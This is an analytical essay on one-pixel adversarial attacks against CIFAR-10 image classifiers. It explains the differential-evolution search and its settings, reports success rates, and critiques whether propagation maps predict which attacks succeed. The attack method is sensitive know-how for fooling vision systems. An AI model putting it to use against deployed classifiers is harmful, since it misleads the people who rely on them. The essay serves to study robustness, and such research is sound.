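# Whether a pixel's influence inside a network predicts adversarial success

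## How a classifier decides, and how a one-pixel attack works

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The most accurate classifiers are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts using labelled pictures. A one-pixel attack is a search for one pixel, and a new colour for it, that change the label the classifier returns. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, were the first to study the attack systematically, and found that it works on a sizeable minority of small photographs.

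A network passes a picture through a stack of layers, and changing a pixel alters the numbers in each of them. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, compared these numbers before and after single-pixel changes and drew the differences layer by layer as "propagation maps". They found that some changes spread strongly to the last layers but left the label as it was, although one would expect larger internal changes to be more likely to change the label. To judge whether the size of the internal change predicts which attempts succeed, we need to know what the internal numbers are and how the network turns them into a label.

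### From pixels to a label

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). Each photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three values between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, so the network receives 3,072 numbers per photograph.

The classifiers are convolutional networks. Their basic part is the filter, a small block of weights, for instance three pixels wide, three high and three colours deep. The network lays the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each value in the patch by the matching weight, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is one activation. Repeating this at every position gives a grid of activations called the filter's feature map. Its values are high wherever the picture resembles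 the pattern in the weights, such as an edge at a certain angle or a blob of one colour.

A layer has many filters, each of which produces one feature map. The first layer of the All Convolutional Network (AllConv), one of three networks that Su and colleagues attacked, has 96 filters. The second layer takes those 96 maps as input, just as the first takes the three colours, and each later layer takes the maps from the layer before it. Pooling shrinks the maps between some of the layers. Max pooling keeps the largest activation in each small block, and average pooling keeps the mean. VGG16, another of the three networks, has 13 convolutional layers and pools five times, halving the width each time, so a 32-by-32 grid ends up as a single cell in each of 512 maps.

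The final layer turns these pooled features into one raw score per class, called a logit. It computes each logit by multiplying every feature by a weight specific to that class and adding up the results. AllConv and the third network, Network in Network (NiN), pool last instead. Their last convolution makes ten maps, one for each class, and the network averages each map to get that class's logit. The class with the highest logit is the predicted class.

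Logits can be any size and can be negative, so classifiers usually convert them into probabilities with the softmax function. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

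### The margin

The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the highest logit among the other classes. After a perturbation changes the image, we still compute the margin for the class the network originally predicted. If this margin falls below zero, the predicted label changes, which we call a flip.

A network with two classes might give "cat" a logit of 3 and "dog" a logit of 1. The margin is then 2, and softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 0.88. With two classes, $p_1/p_2 = e^{z_1 - z_2}$, so the log-odds of the prediction always equal the margin. Here the odds are about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. If a perturbation lowers the "cat" logit by 0.5 and raises the "dog" logit by 1, the margin drops to 0.5 and the probability of "cat" to about 0.62, so the network still predicts "cat". Applying the same change again lowers the margin to −1, and the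 prediction becomes "dog".

With more than two classes, the margin alone does not determine the probability, because the margin depends only on the strongest rival while the probability depends on all of them. In a ten-class network, a margin of 2 can give a probability of 0.88 if eight of the nine rivals are negligible, but only 0.45 if all nine have the same score. The winning class can have a probability well under one half.

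When a classifier's confidence is near 100%, it can barely change even if the logits change a lot. In the two-class case, a fall from 99.9% to 99% reduces the logit margin by about 2.3, and so does a fall from 99% to roughly 91%, although the first drop is less than one percentage point and the second is about eight.

### Limiting how much changes, or how many pixels change

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original by some measure of distance but shifts the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. Vargas and Su require only that the top class change. This affects how many attacks count as successes, because an untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to reach a particular one.

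An attack must define what counts as a "similar" picture, usually by limiting how *much* the picture changes. The attacker may change every pixel, but each value may move only a few steps out of 255, or the total length of the change must stay under some bound. The one-pixel attack instead limits how *many* pixels change. The number of changed entries is called the $L_0$ norm, and here the count (of pixels, not colour values) may not exceed one. The pixel's new colour can be anything. In Su and colleagues' experiments on three CIFAR-10 networks, successful attacks moved each colour value of the chosen pixel by 123 to 145 on average, around half the available range. A person who knows where to look can often see the changed pixel.

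The two limits lead to different kinds of perturbation, and results for one may not hold for the other. *USAD* (2026), a paper on the statistical detection of adversarial images, mainly tests perturbations spread over the whole image. It tests sparse attacks separately, with budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels, because sparse changes distort images in a qualitatively different way.

Geometrically, a picture is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A conventional attack can move that point a short distance in any direction. A one-pixel attack can change only the few coordinates that describe one pixel, but it can change them as far as the colour range permits. A small photograph with 1,024 pixels and nearly 17 million possible colours per pixel still allows about 17 billion such changes.

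### The search, step by step

Many attacks follow the network's gradients, which show how each input value affects the output. An attacker can compute gradients directly only with access to the network's weights. NIST uses "white-box" for attacks with full knowledge of the model and "black-box" for attacks that can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. The one-pixel attack is close to black-box, because the only information it needs from the model is the probabilities it returns. Su and colleagues call it "semi-black-box", since it would not work on a service that returned only a label.

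The attack uses differential evolution instead of gradients. This search method improves a population of candidate solutions by recombining them. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's coordinates and three for its new colour. The search starts with 400 candidates, drawing their coordinates uniformly over the picture and their colour values from a bell curve centred on 128 with a standard deviation of 127, so extreme colours are common among them. For each candidate, it changes the pixel, runs the classifier and records the probability of the true class, which the untargeted version of the attack tries to minimise.

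Then comes breeding. For each of the 400 places in the population, the search picks three different candidates at random, takes the difference between two of them, halves it and adds it to the third:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{r1} + 0.5\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3})$$

Suppose the three are (10, 20, 200, 50, 30), (14, 18, 255, 0, 0) and (8, 22, 155, 100, 40). Half the difference between the last two is (3, −2, 50, −50, −20). Adding this to the first gives the new candidate, (13, 18, 250, 0, 10), a nearly pure red pixel three columns and two rows away from the first. The factor 0.5 is the scale parameter. Textbook differential evolution then mixes some of the new candidate's numbers with those of the old one, a step called crossover, but Su and colleagues leave it out.

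The search compares each new candidate only with the old one it would replace, and keeps whichever gives the true class the lower probability. Because no candidate has to beat the whole population, the search can keep exploring several promising regions of the picture at once. The length of its jumps depends on the differences between candidates, so the jumps are long while the candidates are scattered and get shorter as they gather around a few pixels.

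The search runs for at most 100 generations, or roughly 40,000 trials of the classifier. On the original CIFAR-10 images, it stops as soon as another class overtakes the true one. The search lowers the probability of the true class, which is not quite the same as lowering the margin. That probability can fall because many other classes each gain a little, even if none of them comes close to overtaking the true class. Vargas and Su mention the alternative of minimising the gap between the two highest probabilities, but they too use the original settings.

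### How often it succeeds

Su and colleagues ran the untargeted attack on 500 photographs from the original CIFAR-10 test set, all of which the network had classified correctly.

| Network | Images flipped | Images that resisted | Average probability of the wrong class after a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 22.60% | 77.40% | 56.57% |
| NiN | 35.20% | 64.80% | 60.08% |
| VGG16 | 31.40% | 68.60% | 53.58% |

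The attack therefore failed on most images. The higher rates often quoted from the same paper, 63% to 72%, come from a noisier version of the test set on the competition site Kaggle. Causing a particular misclassification was much harder than causing any misclassification, and targeted attacks on the original images succeeded 3% to 6% of the time. For comparison, Su and colleagues list an earlier attack that changes about 30 pixels and causes errors on nearly 98% of images with NiN and VGG16, and a gradient attack that changes all 1,024 pixels and causes errors on more than 90%.

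The probabilities in the last column are modest partly because of the stopping rule. A search that stops at the first flip tends to stop just past the boundary, where the margin is barely negative, so these figures are little evidence of how far one pixel could push the network if the search continued.

An image "resisted" if this search found no one-pixel change that worked in its forty thousand trials. Those trials cover a tiny fraction of the 17 billion possible changes, and Su and colleagues expect that a longer search or a larger population would flip more images. The networks also classified about 83% to 87% of ordinary test images correctly, which was modest for CIFAR-10 even in 2017.

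Another test used 105 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, at 227 by 227 pixels. One pixel is about 0.002% of a picture that size, compared with 0.1% in CIFAR-10. On AlexNet, an older convolutional network, the attack changed the predicted class for 16.04% of the images, with the same number of trials as before and a search space 50 times larger. The winning wrong class had an average probability of 22.91%, which was enough because every other class had less.

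Here, a failed attack is a single perturbation that leaves the predicted class unchanged. Failures are common. Even a search that ends in a flip usually first tries many pixels that don't change the label, often on the same photograph and sometimes right beside the pixel that works. This makes it possible to compare successes with failures. A flip requires some change in the last feature maps, since the network computes the logits from those maps alone. Experiments are needed to determine whether a larger change makes a flip more likely.

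### How broad the evidence is

Experiments on one-pixel attacks cover a narrow range of images. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, selected 32 studies published between October 2017 and February 2026 and rated only four as high in dataset diversity. Most of the rest use CIFAR-10, synthetic grids or MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each pixel carries a larger share of the content in such small images, and Morshed and colleagues warn that these tests may overstate the danger to real systems. They count 28 studies as reproducible, but only two came with complete code, so most of the 28 would have to be rebuilt from their written descriptions. They also caution against ranking attacks by reported success rates, because the studies differ in images, networks and goals.

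I would not lean on the review's exact counts.

The selection began with 3,929 records, 3,113 of them from Google Scholar, and the review reports removing 3,647 as duplicates. Overlap between the three databases cannot account for that many unless Google Scholar listed the same works repeatedly. The review's general findings are easier to trust because its lists of datasets and networks support them.

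Those lists also consist almost entirely of convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process the patches as a sequence, are now common in image recognition. Morshed and colleagues think working in patches might dilute the effect of a single pixel, but they say that none of the 32 studies in their sample tested whether it protects a network against a one-pixel change.

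## How one pixel's change spreads through a network, and how the spread is measured

Suppose an attacker raises the red value of one pixel in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 150 and changes nothing else. If the first layer's filters are three pixels wide and three high, each filter covers that pixel in only nine positions, so only a 3-by-3 block of its feature map can change. Before the network sets negative sums to zero, each cell in the block changes by 150 times one of the filter's nine red weights, which appear in the block upside down and back to front. The change is therefore large for filters with large red weights and almost zero for filters whose red weights are near zero.

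The second layer takes weighted sums over these changed cells, across all the feature maps at once, so the changes may add up or cancel. We can work out the width of the affected region from the network's design alone, but the strength of the change depends on the weights and the picture.

### How far the change can reach

Each 3-by-3 convolution that moves one position at a time (a stride of 1) widens the region affected by a changed pixel by one position on each side. The region is 3-by-3 after one such layer, 5-by-5 after two, and 15-by-15 after seven.

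Most of the literature does this sum from the other end. The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input image that can affect it. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "projective field" for the opposite view, the set of units to which one unit sends its output. With strides of 1 the two have the same width, apart from cropping at the edges of the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of the receptive field after $L$ layers as

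$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1}$$

where $k_l$ is the filter width of layer $l$ and $s_l$ its stride. For seven 3-by-3 layers of stride 1 this is 1 + 7 × 2 = 15.

A layer of stride 2 skips every other position, so its feature map is half as wide. The affected region then covers fewer cells, but each step between cells spans two pixels of the image, so every later layer widens the receptive field by twice as much. Pooling has the same effect, since it also combines the values in a small block and then skips positions. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, works on each cell separately, so it doesn't widen the receptive field. Once training is over, batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map, doesn't widen it either.

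Vargas and Su's experiments used a residual network, or ResNet. Its layers are grouped into short blocks, and a shortcut adds each block's input to its output. A change can therefore reach the last layer by many routes, some of which skip most of the convolutions. When the routes are spatially aligned, the longest one determines the receptive field.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced residual networks, describes versions for CIFAR-10 whose feature maps are 32, then 16, then 8 cells wide. The smallest has 19 convolutions, all 3-by-3. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), which presents a defence against small adversarial stickers, gives a formula for how many cells a change can reach. A change $p$ pixels wide reaches at most $\lceil (p + r - 1)/s \rceil$ cells along each axis, where $r$ is the width in pixels of a cell's receptive field and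 $s$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells. For a single pixel, the limit is $r/s$, rounded up.

| After convolution | Size of feature map | Receptive field | What one pixel can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 × 32 | 3 × 3 | 3 × 3 cells |
| 7 | 32 × 32 | 15 × 15 | 15 × 15 cells |
| 8 (stride 2) | 16 × 16 | 17 × 17 | up to 9 × 9 cells |
| 13 | 16 × 16 | 37 × 37 | the whole map, from a central pixel |
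| 19 | 8 × 8 | 81 × 81 | the whole map, from any pixel |

By the end of the network, even a corner pixel can affect every cell in the feature map. This is also true of VGG16, which has no shortcut connections, because its receptive field is 212 pixels wide and its CIFAR-10 input is 32 pixels wide.

Depth makes it possible for one pixel's influence to spread over an entire feature map. In a deep network on 32-by-32 images, the architecture connects every pixel to every cell of the last maps, whether or not changing that pixel can ever flip the label. Vargas and Su call it surprising that the influence can spread this widely in the deeper layers, and they stress that this happens "even in extremely deep networks", but because the architecture allows it for every pixel, wide spread on its own is poor evidence of vulnerability.

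An experiment by Xiang and colleagues shows that a patch can reach a cell without making it favour a wrong class. They attacked ResNet-50, whose receptive field is 483 pixels wide, with a patch covering 3% of each CIFAR-10 image. They then passed each cell of the last feature maps through the final layer separately to see which class it favoured. The attack made the network misclassify 95.5% of the images and raised the share of cells favouring a wrong class from 27% to 67%. The remaining third still favoured the right class, although the patch lay inside every cell's receptive field. The same paper also uses networks with receptive fields as small as 9 by 9 pixels. Designers can choose such networks to limit how far a local change spreads, but doing so reduces accuracy somewhat.

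### What happens to its strength

ReLU can shrink a change in its input or leave it the same size. If the input rises from 2 to 3, the output also rises by 1. If the input rises from −0.5 to −0.1, the output stays at zero. If the input rises from −0.5 to 0.3, a change of 0.8, the output rises by only 0.3.

Max pooling can also delete a change. If a block contains 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, raising the 0.5 to 0.8 has no effect, because the maximum is still 0.9. Average pooling would pass on a quarter of that change. In a trained network, batch normalisation multiplies each feature map by one fixed number and adds another. The added number cancels when we subtract the original map from the perturbed one, but the multiplier remains and may strengthen or weaken the change.

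In a residual block the output is $y = F(x) + x$, where $F$ stands for the block's convolutions. Writing $x'$ and $y'$ for the perturbed values, we get

$$y' - y = (x' - x) + \big(F(x') - F(x)\big)$$

The shortcut carries the incoming change at full strength, and the change fades only if the convolutions' output offsets it or the ReLU after the addition clips it. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* reports that trained blocks generally have small responses $F(x)$. This suggests that much of the change travels through the shortcuts, although a block with a small response to an ordinary picture could still respond strongly to an unusual pixel.

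Convolutions have the least predictable effect. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives a limit for ReLU networks without shortcuts. Let $\delta_l$ be the list of all changes in layer $l$ and $\|\delta_l\|$ its length, the square root of the sum of squares. Then

$$\|\delta_l\| \le \sigma_{\max}(W_l)\,\|\delta_{l-1}\|$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(W_l)$, the spectral norm, is the most that the layer's weights can stretch any input. The paper describes a layer with a value above 1 as amplifying the perturbation, which is stronger than the inequality allows. Below 1, the change has to shrink. Above 1 it may grow, but only if it points in a direction that the weights stretch, and a one-pixel change may not.

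The strength of the change also varies across the affected region. In a single row of cells, with convolutions three wide and every weight equal to one, a change of 1 becomes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 after two layers, because three routes lead from the pixel to the middle cell and only one leads to each end. After seven layers, 393 routes lead to the middle cell and still only one leads to each end. In two dimensions, the change at the middle of the 15-by-15 region is 393², or about 154,000, times the change at a corner, and the central 9-by-9 block holds about 94% of the total change.

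Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that this bell shape arises generally in stacks of convolutions with equal or random weights. The width of the region with a noticeable effect grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. They also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 to 89% accuracy. Its receptive field was 74 pixels wide, yet the pixels with a noticeable effect on a central unit did not fill the 32-by-32 image. This region had grown considerably during training, so the architecture sets only the initial bell shape.

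Luo and colleagues measured derivatives, which describe the response to a very small change. One-pixel attacks usually change the colour a lot, which can switch many ReLUs on or off, so derivatives may not predict their effect well. We still expect the change to be strongest near the pixel's own position, but measuring its strength for a given pixel, colour and picture requires running the network with and without the change and comparing the results.

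### Propagation maps

That comparison is what a propagation map records. A layer may have dozens of feature maps, so Vargas and Su reduce the differences at each position to one number. Let $A_{i,k}(a,b)$ be the activation of filter $k$ in layer $i$ at position $(a,b)$ for the original image, and $A'_{i,k}(a,b)$ the same activation for the perturbed one. The first version of the map keeps the largest difference:

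$$\mathrm{PM}_{\max}(a,b) = \max_k \left| A_{i,k}(a,b) - A'_{i,k}(a,b) \right|$$

The other takes the average over the layer's $n$ filters:

$$\mathrm{PM}_{\mathrm{avg}}(a,b) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_k \left| A_{i,k}(a,b) - A'_{i,k}(a,b) \right|$$

Suppose a layer has four filters whose activations at some position are 2, 0, 5 and 1 before the attack and 5, 0, 2 and 1 after it. Two of them change by 3 and the other two stay the same, so PMmax, the largest absolute change, is 3 and PMavg, the average absolute change, is 1.5.

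The formulas in the 2019 preprint omit the vertical bars, which discard the sign of each difference, but the 2020 workshop version includes them. In the example, the signed differences of −3, 0, 3 and 0 average to zero, so a signed PMavg would show nothing at a position where half the filters changed a lot. A signed maximum would pick up only activations that fell, because the formula subtracts the perturbed value from the original. A pixel that raised activations everywhere would therefore leave the map blank or negative. The missing bars are probably a slip, since the phrase "absolute difference values" appears in the 2019 abstract and both versions describe the maps in the same words. Anyone rebuilding the method should use the 2020 formulas.

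To draw a map, Vargas and Su set the brightest colour in each layer to the largest activation that the original image produced there. If that activation was 6, a difference of 3 gets a colour halfway up the scale. A bright spot therefore means the attack changed an activation by about as much as the layer's largest original activation. This scaling keeps the maps readable across layers with very different ranges, but the same brightness can stand for different amounts of change in two layers or two photographs. One unusually high activation in the original would also make the rest of that layer's map look dim.

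Reducing each position to a single number discards much of the information. The maps do not show whether an activation rose or fell. PMmax doesn't show which filter changed, or whether one filter out of 64 changed or all of them did. A propagation map also doesn't distinguish filters that respond to patterns important for the predicted class from those that respond to patterns that barely affect it. The maps stop before the final layer, so they contain no information about the margin. Vargas and Su don't say whether they took the activations before or after ReLU. If they took them before, a map would include changes among negative values that ReLU then sets to zero.

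Other measures of strength give up the picture in exchange for a number that is easier to compare. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, take all the activations of layer $k$ as one list $z_k$ of $D_k$ numbers and compute

$$d_k = \frac{\| z_k(x') - z_k(x) \|^2}{D_k}$$

for the original image $x$ and the perturbed image $x'$. Dividing $d_{k+1}$ by $d_k$ (plus a tiny constant, to avoid dividing by zero) then gives the growth from one layer to the next. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, the single largest step accounted for about 70% of the summed growth ratios on average when the perturbation came from an attack. The squares matter here. If one activation in four moves by 4, or if all four move by 1, the average absolute difference is 1 either way, but $d_k$ is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second. PMavg can therefore stay flat through a layer where $d_k$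 jumps.

### The map of a successful attack

Vargas and Su show the maps for a CIFAR-10 image that their ResNet labelled "automobile" after one pixel changed. In PMmax, the difference starts small and close to the pixel, then spreads in the deeper layers. In the last layer, it is strong over more than a quarter of the map. If the network had the standard CIFAR-10 layout, which they don't specify, the last map has 64 cells, and the pixel could affect all of them. The strength of the difference is notable because changing one pixel in 1,024 altered some of the last activations by nearly as much as the layer's highest original value.

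PMmax grows in some layers and fades slightly in others, in what Vargas and Su call "a sort of wave behavior". Some of that may come from the colour scale, because the same difference looks dimmer in a layer with a higher maximum. PMavg stays at about the same level throughout, and Vargas and Su conclude from it that the difference is concentrated in some of the feature maps. In other words, a few filters change a great deal while most change little, which is when it matters most which filters change.

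They report similar maps for every successful attack they looked at, so the pattern is less likely to be a fluke of one image. They averaged the maps of 318 successful attacks, and the changes in that average also widen and strengthen with depth. They drew the average without the usual colour scale because they wanted to show where the changes fall, so its brightness is a weaker guide to how large the changes are relative to each layer's normal activity.

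A perturbation needs enough influence to change the class, so Vargas and Su find the resemblance unsurprising. But some failed attacks spread just as strongly, so strong spread does not by itself indicate success.

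## Attacks that spread strongly and still fail

Vargas and Su examined three single-pixel changes that did not alter the predicted class of a CIFAR-10 photograph. They used a ResNet and PMmax maps, as they had for the successful "automobile" attack. A PMmax map shows the largest change in any of a layer's filters at each position. One failed attack had hardly any influence on the last layer, but the other two had about as much as the successful one.

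### The cat, the horse and the airplane

In the cat photograph, Vargas and Su moved the pixel to a position where the attack failed and the network still predicted "cat". The pixel's influence was weaker there, and almost imperceptible by the last layer. This fits the natural expectation that a change must still be strong at the end of the network to flip the class.

In the horse photograph, the pixel's influence was at least as strong as in the successful attack, yet the network still predicted "horse". Its confidence, the probability it gave that class, fell from 99% to 52%. Vargas and Su consider the objection that this attack nearly worked and only needed to be slightly stronger. They answer it with the airplane example, where the influence behaved similarly but the confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

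| Prediction after the change | Outcome | Influence in the last layer | Confidence in the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | Flip | Strong over more than a quarter of the map | Not reported |
| Cat | Failed | Almost imperceptible | Not reported |
| Horse | Failed | As strong as in the flip, or stronger | 99% to 52% |
| Airplane | Failed | Similar to the horse | 100% to 99% |

Vargas and Su conclude that a failed attack can still have a high influence in the last layer, depending on the pixel's position and the image. Their 2019 preprint emphasizes this more. It lists the "surprisingly similar behavior" of successful and failed attacks among the paper's main achievements, and adds that a failed attack can have a high influence in every layer even when the confidence doesn't fall. The 2020 workshop version omits that list.

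The judgement "as strong" is based on colours, which show each change relative to the photograph's highest activations. Vargas and Su give no raw values for either map, so the comparison holds only in relative terms.

They also don't explain how they chose the horse and airplane pixels. They may have moved the pixel of a working attack, as they did for the cat, or taken the pixels from failed searches. We can't tell whether failed attacks often spread strongly or whether these two were exceptions among many that spread weakly.

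### What the confidence figures hide

When the confidence starts close to 100%, a fall of one percentage point can be a large change in the logits. The airplane case seems the more striking of the two because a strong internal change apparently had almost no effect on the output, but that effect may be larger than the fall in confidence suggests.

In a network with two classes, the margin equals the log-odds of the prediction. A confidence of 99% corresponds to log-odds of about 4.6, and 52% to about 0.1, so the horse's margin falls by about 4.5. The airplane's fall depends on what "100%" was before rounding. Vargas and Su report neither logits nor unrounded confidences, so the values below are calculated from possible starting points, not measured.

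| Airplane confidence before the change | Log-odds before | Fall in log-odds to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 99.999% | 11.5 | 6.9 |

If the network's initial confidence was above roughly 99.989%, the airplane's log-odds fell further than the horse's. The final 99% is also rounded, so each fall in the table could be up to 0.7 smaller or 0.4 larger. The published percentages are therefore consistent with anything from almost no change in the logits to a change much larger than the horse's.

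CIFAR-10 has ten classes, which widens the range again. The log-odds compare the predicted class with its nine rivals combined, while the margin compares it with the strongest rival alone. That rival holds between a ninth and all of the rivals' total probability, so the margin lies between the log-odds and the log-odds plus ln 9 (about 2.2). At 52%, the horse's margin could have been as low as 0.1, with a single rival at 48%, or as high as 2.3, with nine rivals at about 5% each. The attack nearly flipped the class in the first case but was further from doing so in the second.

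The airplane is still a failed attack with strong influence, but the percentages are not enough to establish that its influence had little effect on the output. The photograph may have started with a large margin, which the attack reduced greatly but did not eliminate.

The same problem affects other work on one-pixel attacks. Morshed and colleagues list seven studies that report changes in confidence and describe the measure as a way to find subtle vulnerabilities when the predicted class stays the same. For highly confident predictions, a change in the margin would reveal much more.

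### The 318 successes and 682 failures

Three maps are too few to show how influence and success are generally related, so Vargas and Su ran 1,000 trials of the attack on the ResNet, of which 318 succeeded and 682 failed. They don't say whether each trial used a different photograph, but that seems likely because the 31.8% success rate is close to the 33% they report for the same type of network on 5,000 photographs.

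For each layer, they averaged the change over all the feature maps and plotted one line for the successes and one for the failures, along with the average activation of the unmodified feature maps for comparison. They concluded that the average difference could not distinguish successes from failures, because the lines for the two groups behaved very similarly.

In the preprint, Vargas and Su also averaged the propagation maps of the 682 failed attacks and compared the result with the average for the 318 successes. Most features of the two averages matched, but the failed attacks tended to lie farther from the centre of the image, and their influence was spread more evenly. The workshop version omits the averaged maps and the discussion of them without giving a reason. It keeps the remark that a contrast with failed attempts would be interesting, then goes straight to the layer averages.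 Someone who reads only that version learns that the groups look alike but doesn't learn that the location of the influence differed somewhat.

The more even spread is hard to interpret because it comes from an average of many maps. In the first layer each attack changes only a few cells, so an average over hundreds of attacks is close to a map of where the pixels were. If the failed pixels lay all over the photographs, their average would look evenly spread even if each pixel's influence were concentrated. The preprint does not distinguish this from the possibility that individual failed attacks spread more widely.

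Another weakness of the layer averages is that they hide how influence is distributed across feature maps. Vargas and Su had already found that the influence of a successful attack is concentrated in some of these maps. Two groups with the same average could differ in how concentrated their influence is and which filters it reaches.

It is also slightly unclear what the plot measures, because neither version of the paper gives the calculation behind it. If the layer averages followed the preprint's formulas, which lack the absolute-value bars, the lines would show the net change instead of the amount of change.

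Vargas and Su give no correlation coefficient or significance test. With 318 attacks in one group and 682 in the other, a standard test would usually detect even a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. A gap that small would hardly help with prediction. If the distributions were bell-shaped, a randomly chosen success would have more influence than a randomly chosen failure about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. But two lines of averages don't show how widely individual attacks vary, so we can't tell whether "very similar" means a gap of a twentieth of a standard deviation or half of one.

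### Which failures entered the comparison

A more serious problem is how the failures were chosen. Each failed trial is a search of roughly 40,000 pixel changes, none of which flipped the class. The 682 searches contain about 27 million failed changes, but the comparison uses only one from each search.

Neither version of the paper identifies the candidate used for each failed attack. It is presumably the best candidate at the end of the search, which is what the method returns. If so, the comparison is between attacks that flipped the class and the search's closest attempts at flipping it, and both groups were selected for their effect on the output.

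The choice of comparison group can change the conclusion, as an invented example shows. Suppose we try 10,000 random pixel changes on one photograph. Of these, 9,000 have weak influence and never flip the class. The other 1,000 have strong influence, and 50 of them flip it. A change picked at random then has a 0.5% chance of success. A change with strong influence has a 5% chance, which is ten times as high, although 95% of the strong changes fail. If we compare the 50 flips only with failures from the strong group, influence appears not to predict success.

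Vargas and Su's comparison could be of this kind, but we can't assume so, because the search selects changes by their effect on the original class's probability, not by their influence. If that effect were unrelated to influence, the selected failures would have no more influence than ordinary ones, and the selection would hide nothing. The lines in the plot could therefore be similar whether there is a useful relationship or none at all. An ordinary sample of failed changes would help distinguish these possibilities.

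The stopping rule may have biased the comparison further. Su and colleagues limited searches to 100 generations and stopped them early at a probability of 90%. Vargas and Su write that they used the same settings, but they don't describe how their searches ended. If successful searches could stop early, the failures probably ran for more generations on average, which could have given them more influence than they would have had after an equally short search.

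### Mixing photographs

If each trial used a new photograph, the successes and failures also come from different photographs. When the network classifies a photograph by a wide margin, changing that classification takes more influence, so the same amount can be enough for one photograph and far too little for another.

In a hypothetical example, the predicted class of photograph A flips whenever the influence exceeds 2, and that of photograph B flips whenever it exceeds 6. The search reaches an influence of 3 on A, which flips the class, and 5 on B, which doesn't. The failed attack therefore has more influence than the successful one. Anyone who saw only the pooled results might conclude that influence is useless or even harmful to an attack, although it predicts the outcome perfectly on each photograph.

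This is an extreme case, and real networks are surely less tidy. But it shows that the relationship between an attack's influence and its success can be different when attacks are pooled across photographs than when they are compared within one photograph. An attacker choosing which pixel of a given photograph to change needs to know the relationship within that photograph, and Vargas and Su's plot shows only the pooled one.

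The cat example comes closest in the paper to a test within one photograph. When Vargas and Su moved the pixel, its influence faded and the attack failed. However, they don't explicitly say that the map of the successful attack came from the same cat, and this is only one observation. It is mild evidence that influence and success can fall together when only the pixel's position changes.

These results all come from a single type of network, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Its shortcut connections carry changes forward at full strength, which may make it unusually easy for a pixel to strongly influence the last layer. In a network where most changes fade before the last layer, the few that reach it might be more likely to flip the prediction.

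### Necessary, sufficient, or just more likely

It is easy to slide between three claims about influence, and the data bear on each of them differently.

Strong influence could be *necessary* for an attack to succeed. The similar maps of Vargas and Su's successful attacks suggest this, but they don't say how many maps they inspected individually, and an average over 318 attacks could easily hide some weak ones. If a photograph starts with a margin close to zero, a slight change in the last feature maps should be enough to change its classification. The weak attack on the cat failed, but we would expect that whether or not a weak attack can ever succeed. The claim is plausible for photographs with a comfortable margin but doubtful as a general rule.

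Strong influence is not *sufficient* for an attack to succeed, because the changes to the horse and the airplane spread strongly without flipping the class. The problems with the statistics don't affect this conclusion, since one exception is enough to refute a claim about every case. Nor can any single cut-off on the brightness of these maps separate the successes from the failures. The horse's influence was at least as strong as that of the successful automobile attack, so any cut-off high enough to exclude the horse would also exclude the automobile.

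Influence could also *rank* attempts, so that a change with more influence is more likely to succeed, with many exceptions either way. Most people who expect larger internal changes to be more dangerous probably mean something like this. The horse and the airplane don't refute it, just as a few smokers who live to ninety don't refute the link between smoking and early death. The 318 successes and 682 failures are some evidence against it, because they suggest that the average change per layer does little to distinguish a successful search on one photograph from a failed search on another. They don't show whether influence would help to rank ordinary pixel changes on the same photograph.

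A direct test would draw a few thousand pixels and colours at random for each photograph and record each change's influence in the last layer and its effect on the margin. Recording the influence would take little extra computation, because the network already computes its feature maps for every prediction. On photographs where some changes flip the class, one could count how often a change that flips it has more influence than one that doesn't. A result near 50% would mean that influence is uninformative, and one near 100% would mean that it ranks attempts almost perfectly. On photographs that never flip, one could check whether changes with more influence lower the margin more. Analysing each photograph separately would remove the differences in starting margin, and drawing at random would avoid the selection that a search introduces.

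### How later work treated the result

Morshed and colleagues mention no replication of the comparison in their 2026 review. They list propagation maps as an analytical tool but do not discuss the failed attacks. Judging by its title, *One Pixel Attack Analysis Using Activation Maps*, a 2021 journal article by Sinha and Saranya, seems the closest to a follow-up among the papers they list. The review cites it for success rates of 63% to 71% on CIFAR-10 and for the observation that low-resolution photographs are easier to attack than high-resolution ones. Neither finding shows whether failed attacks have less influence than successful ones.

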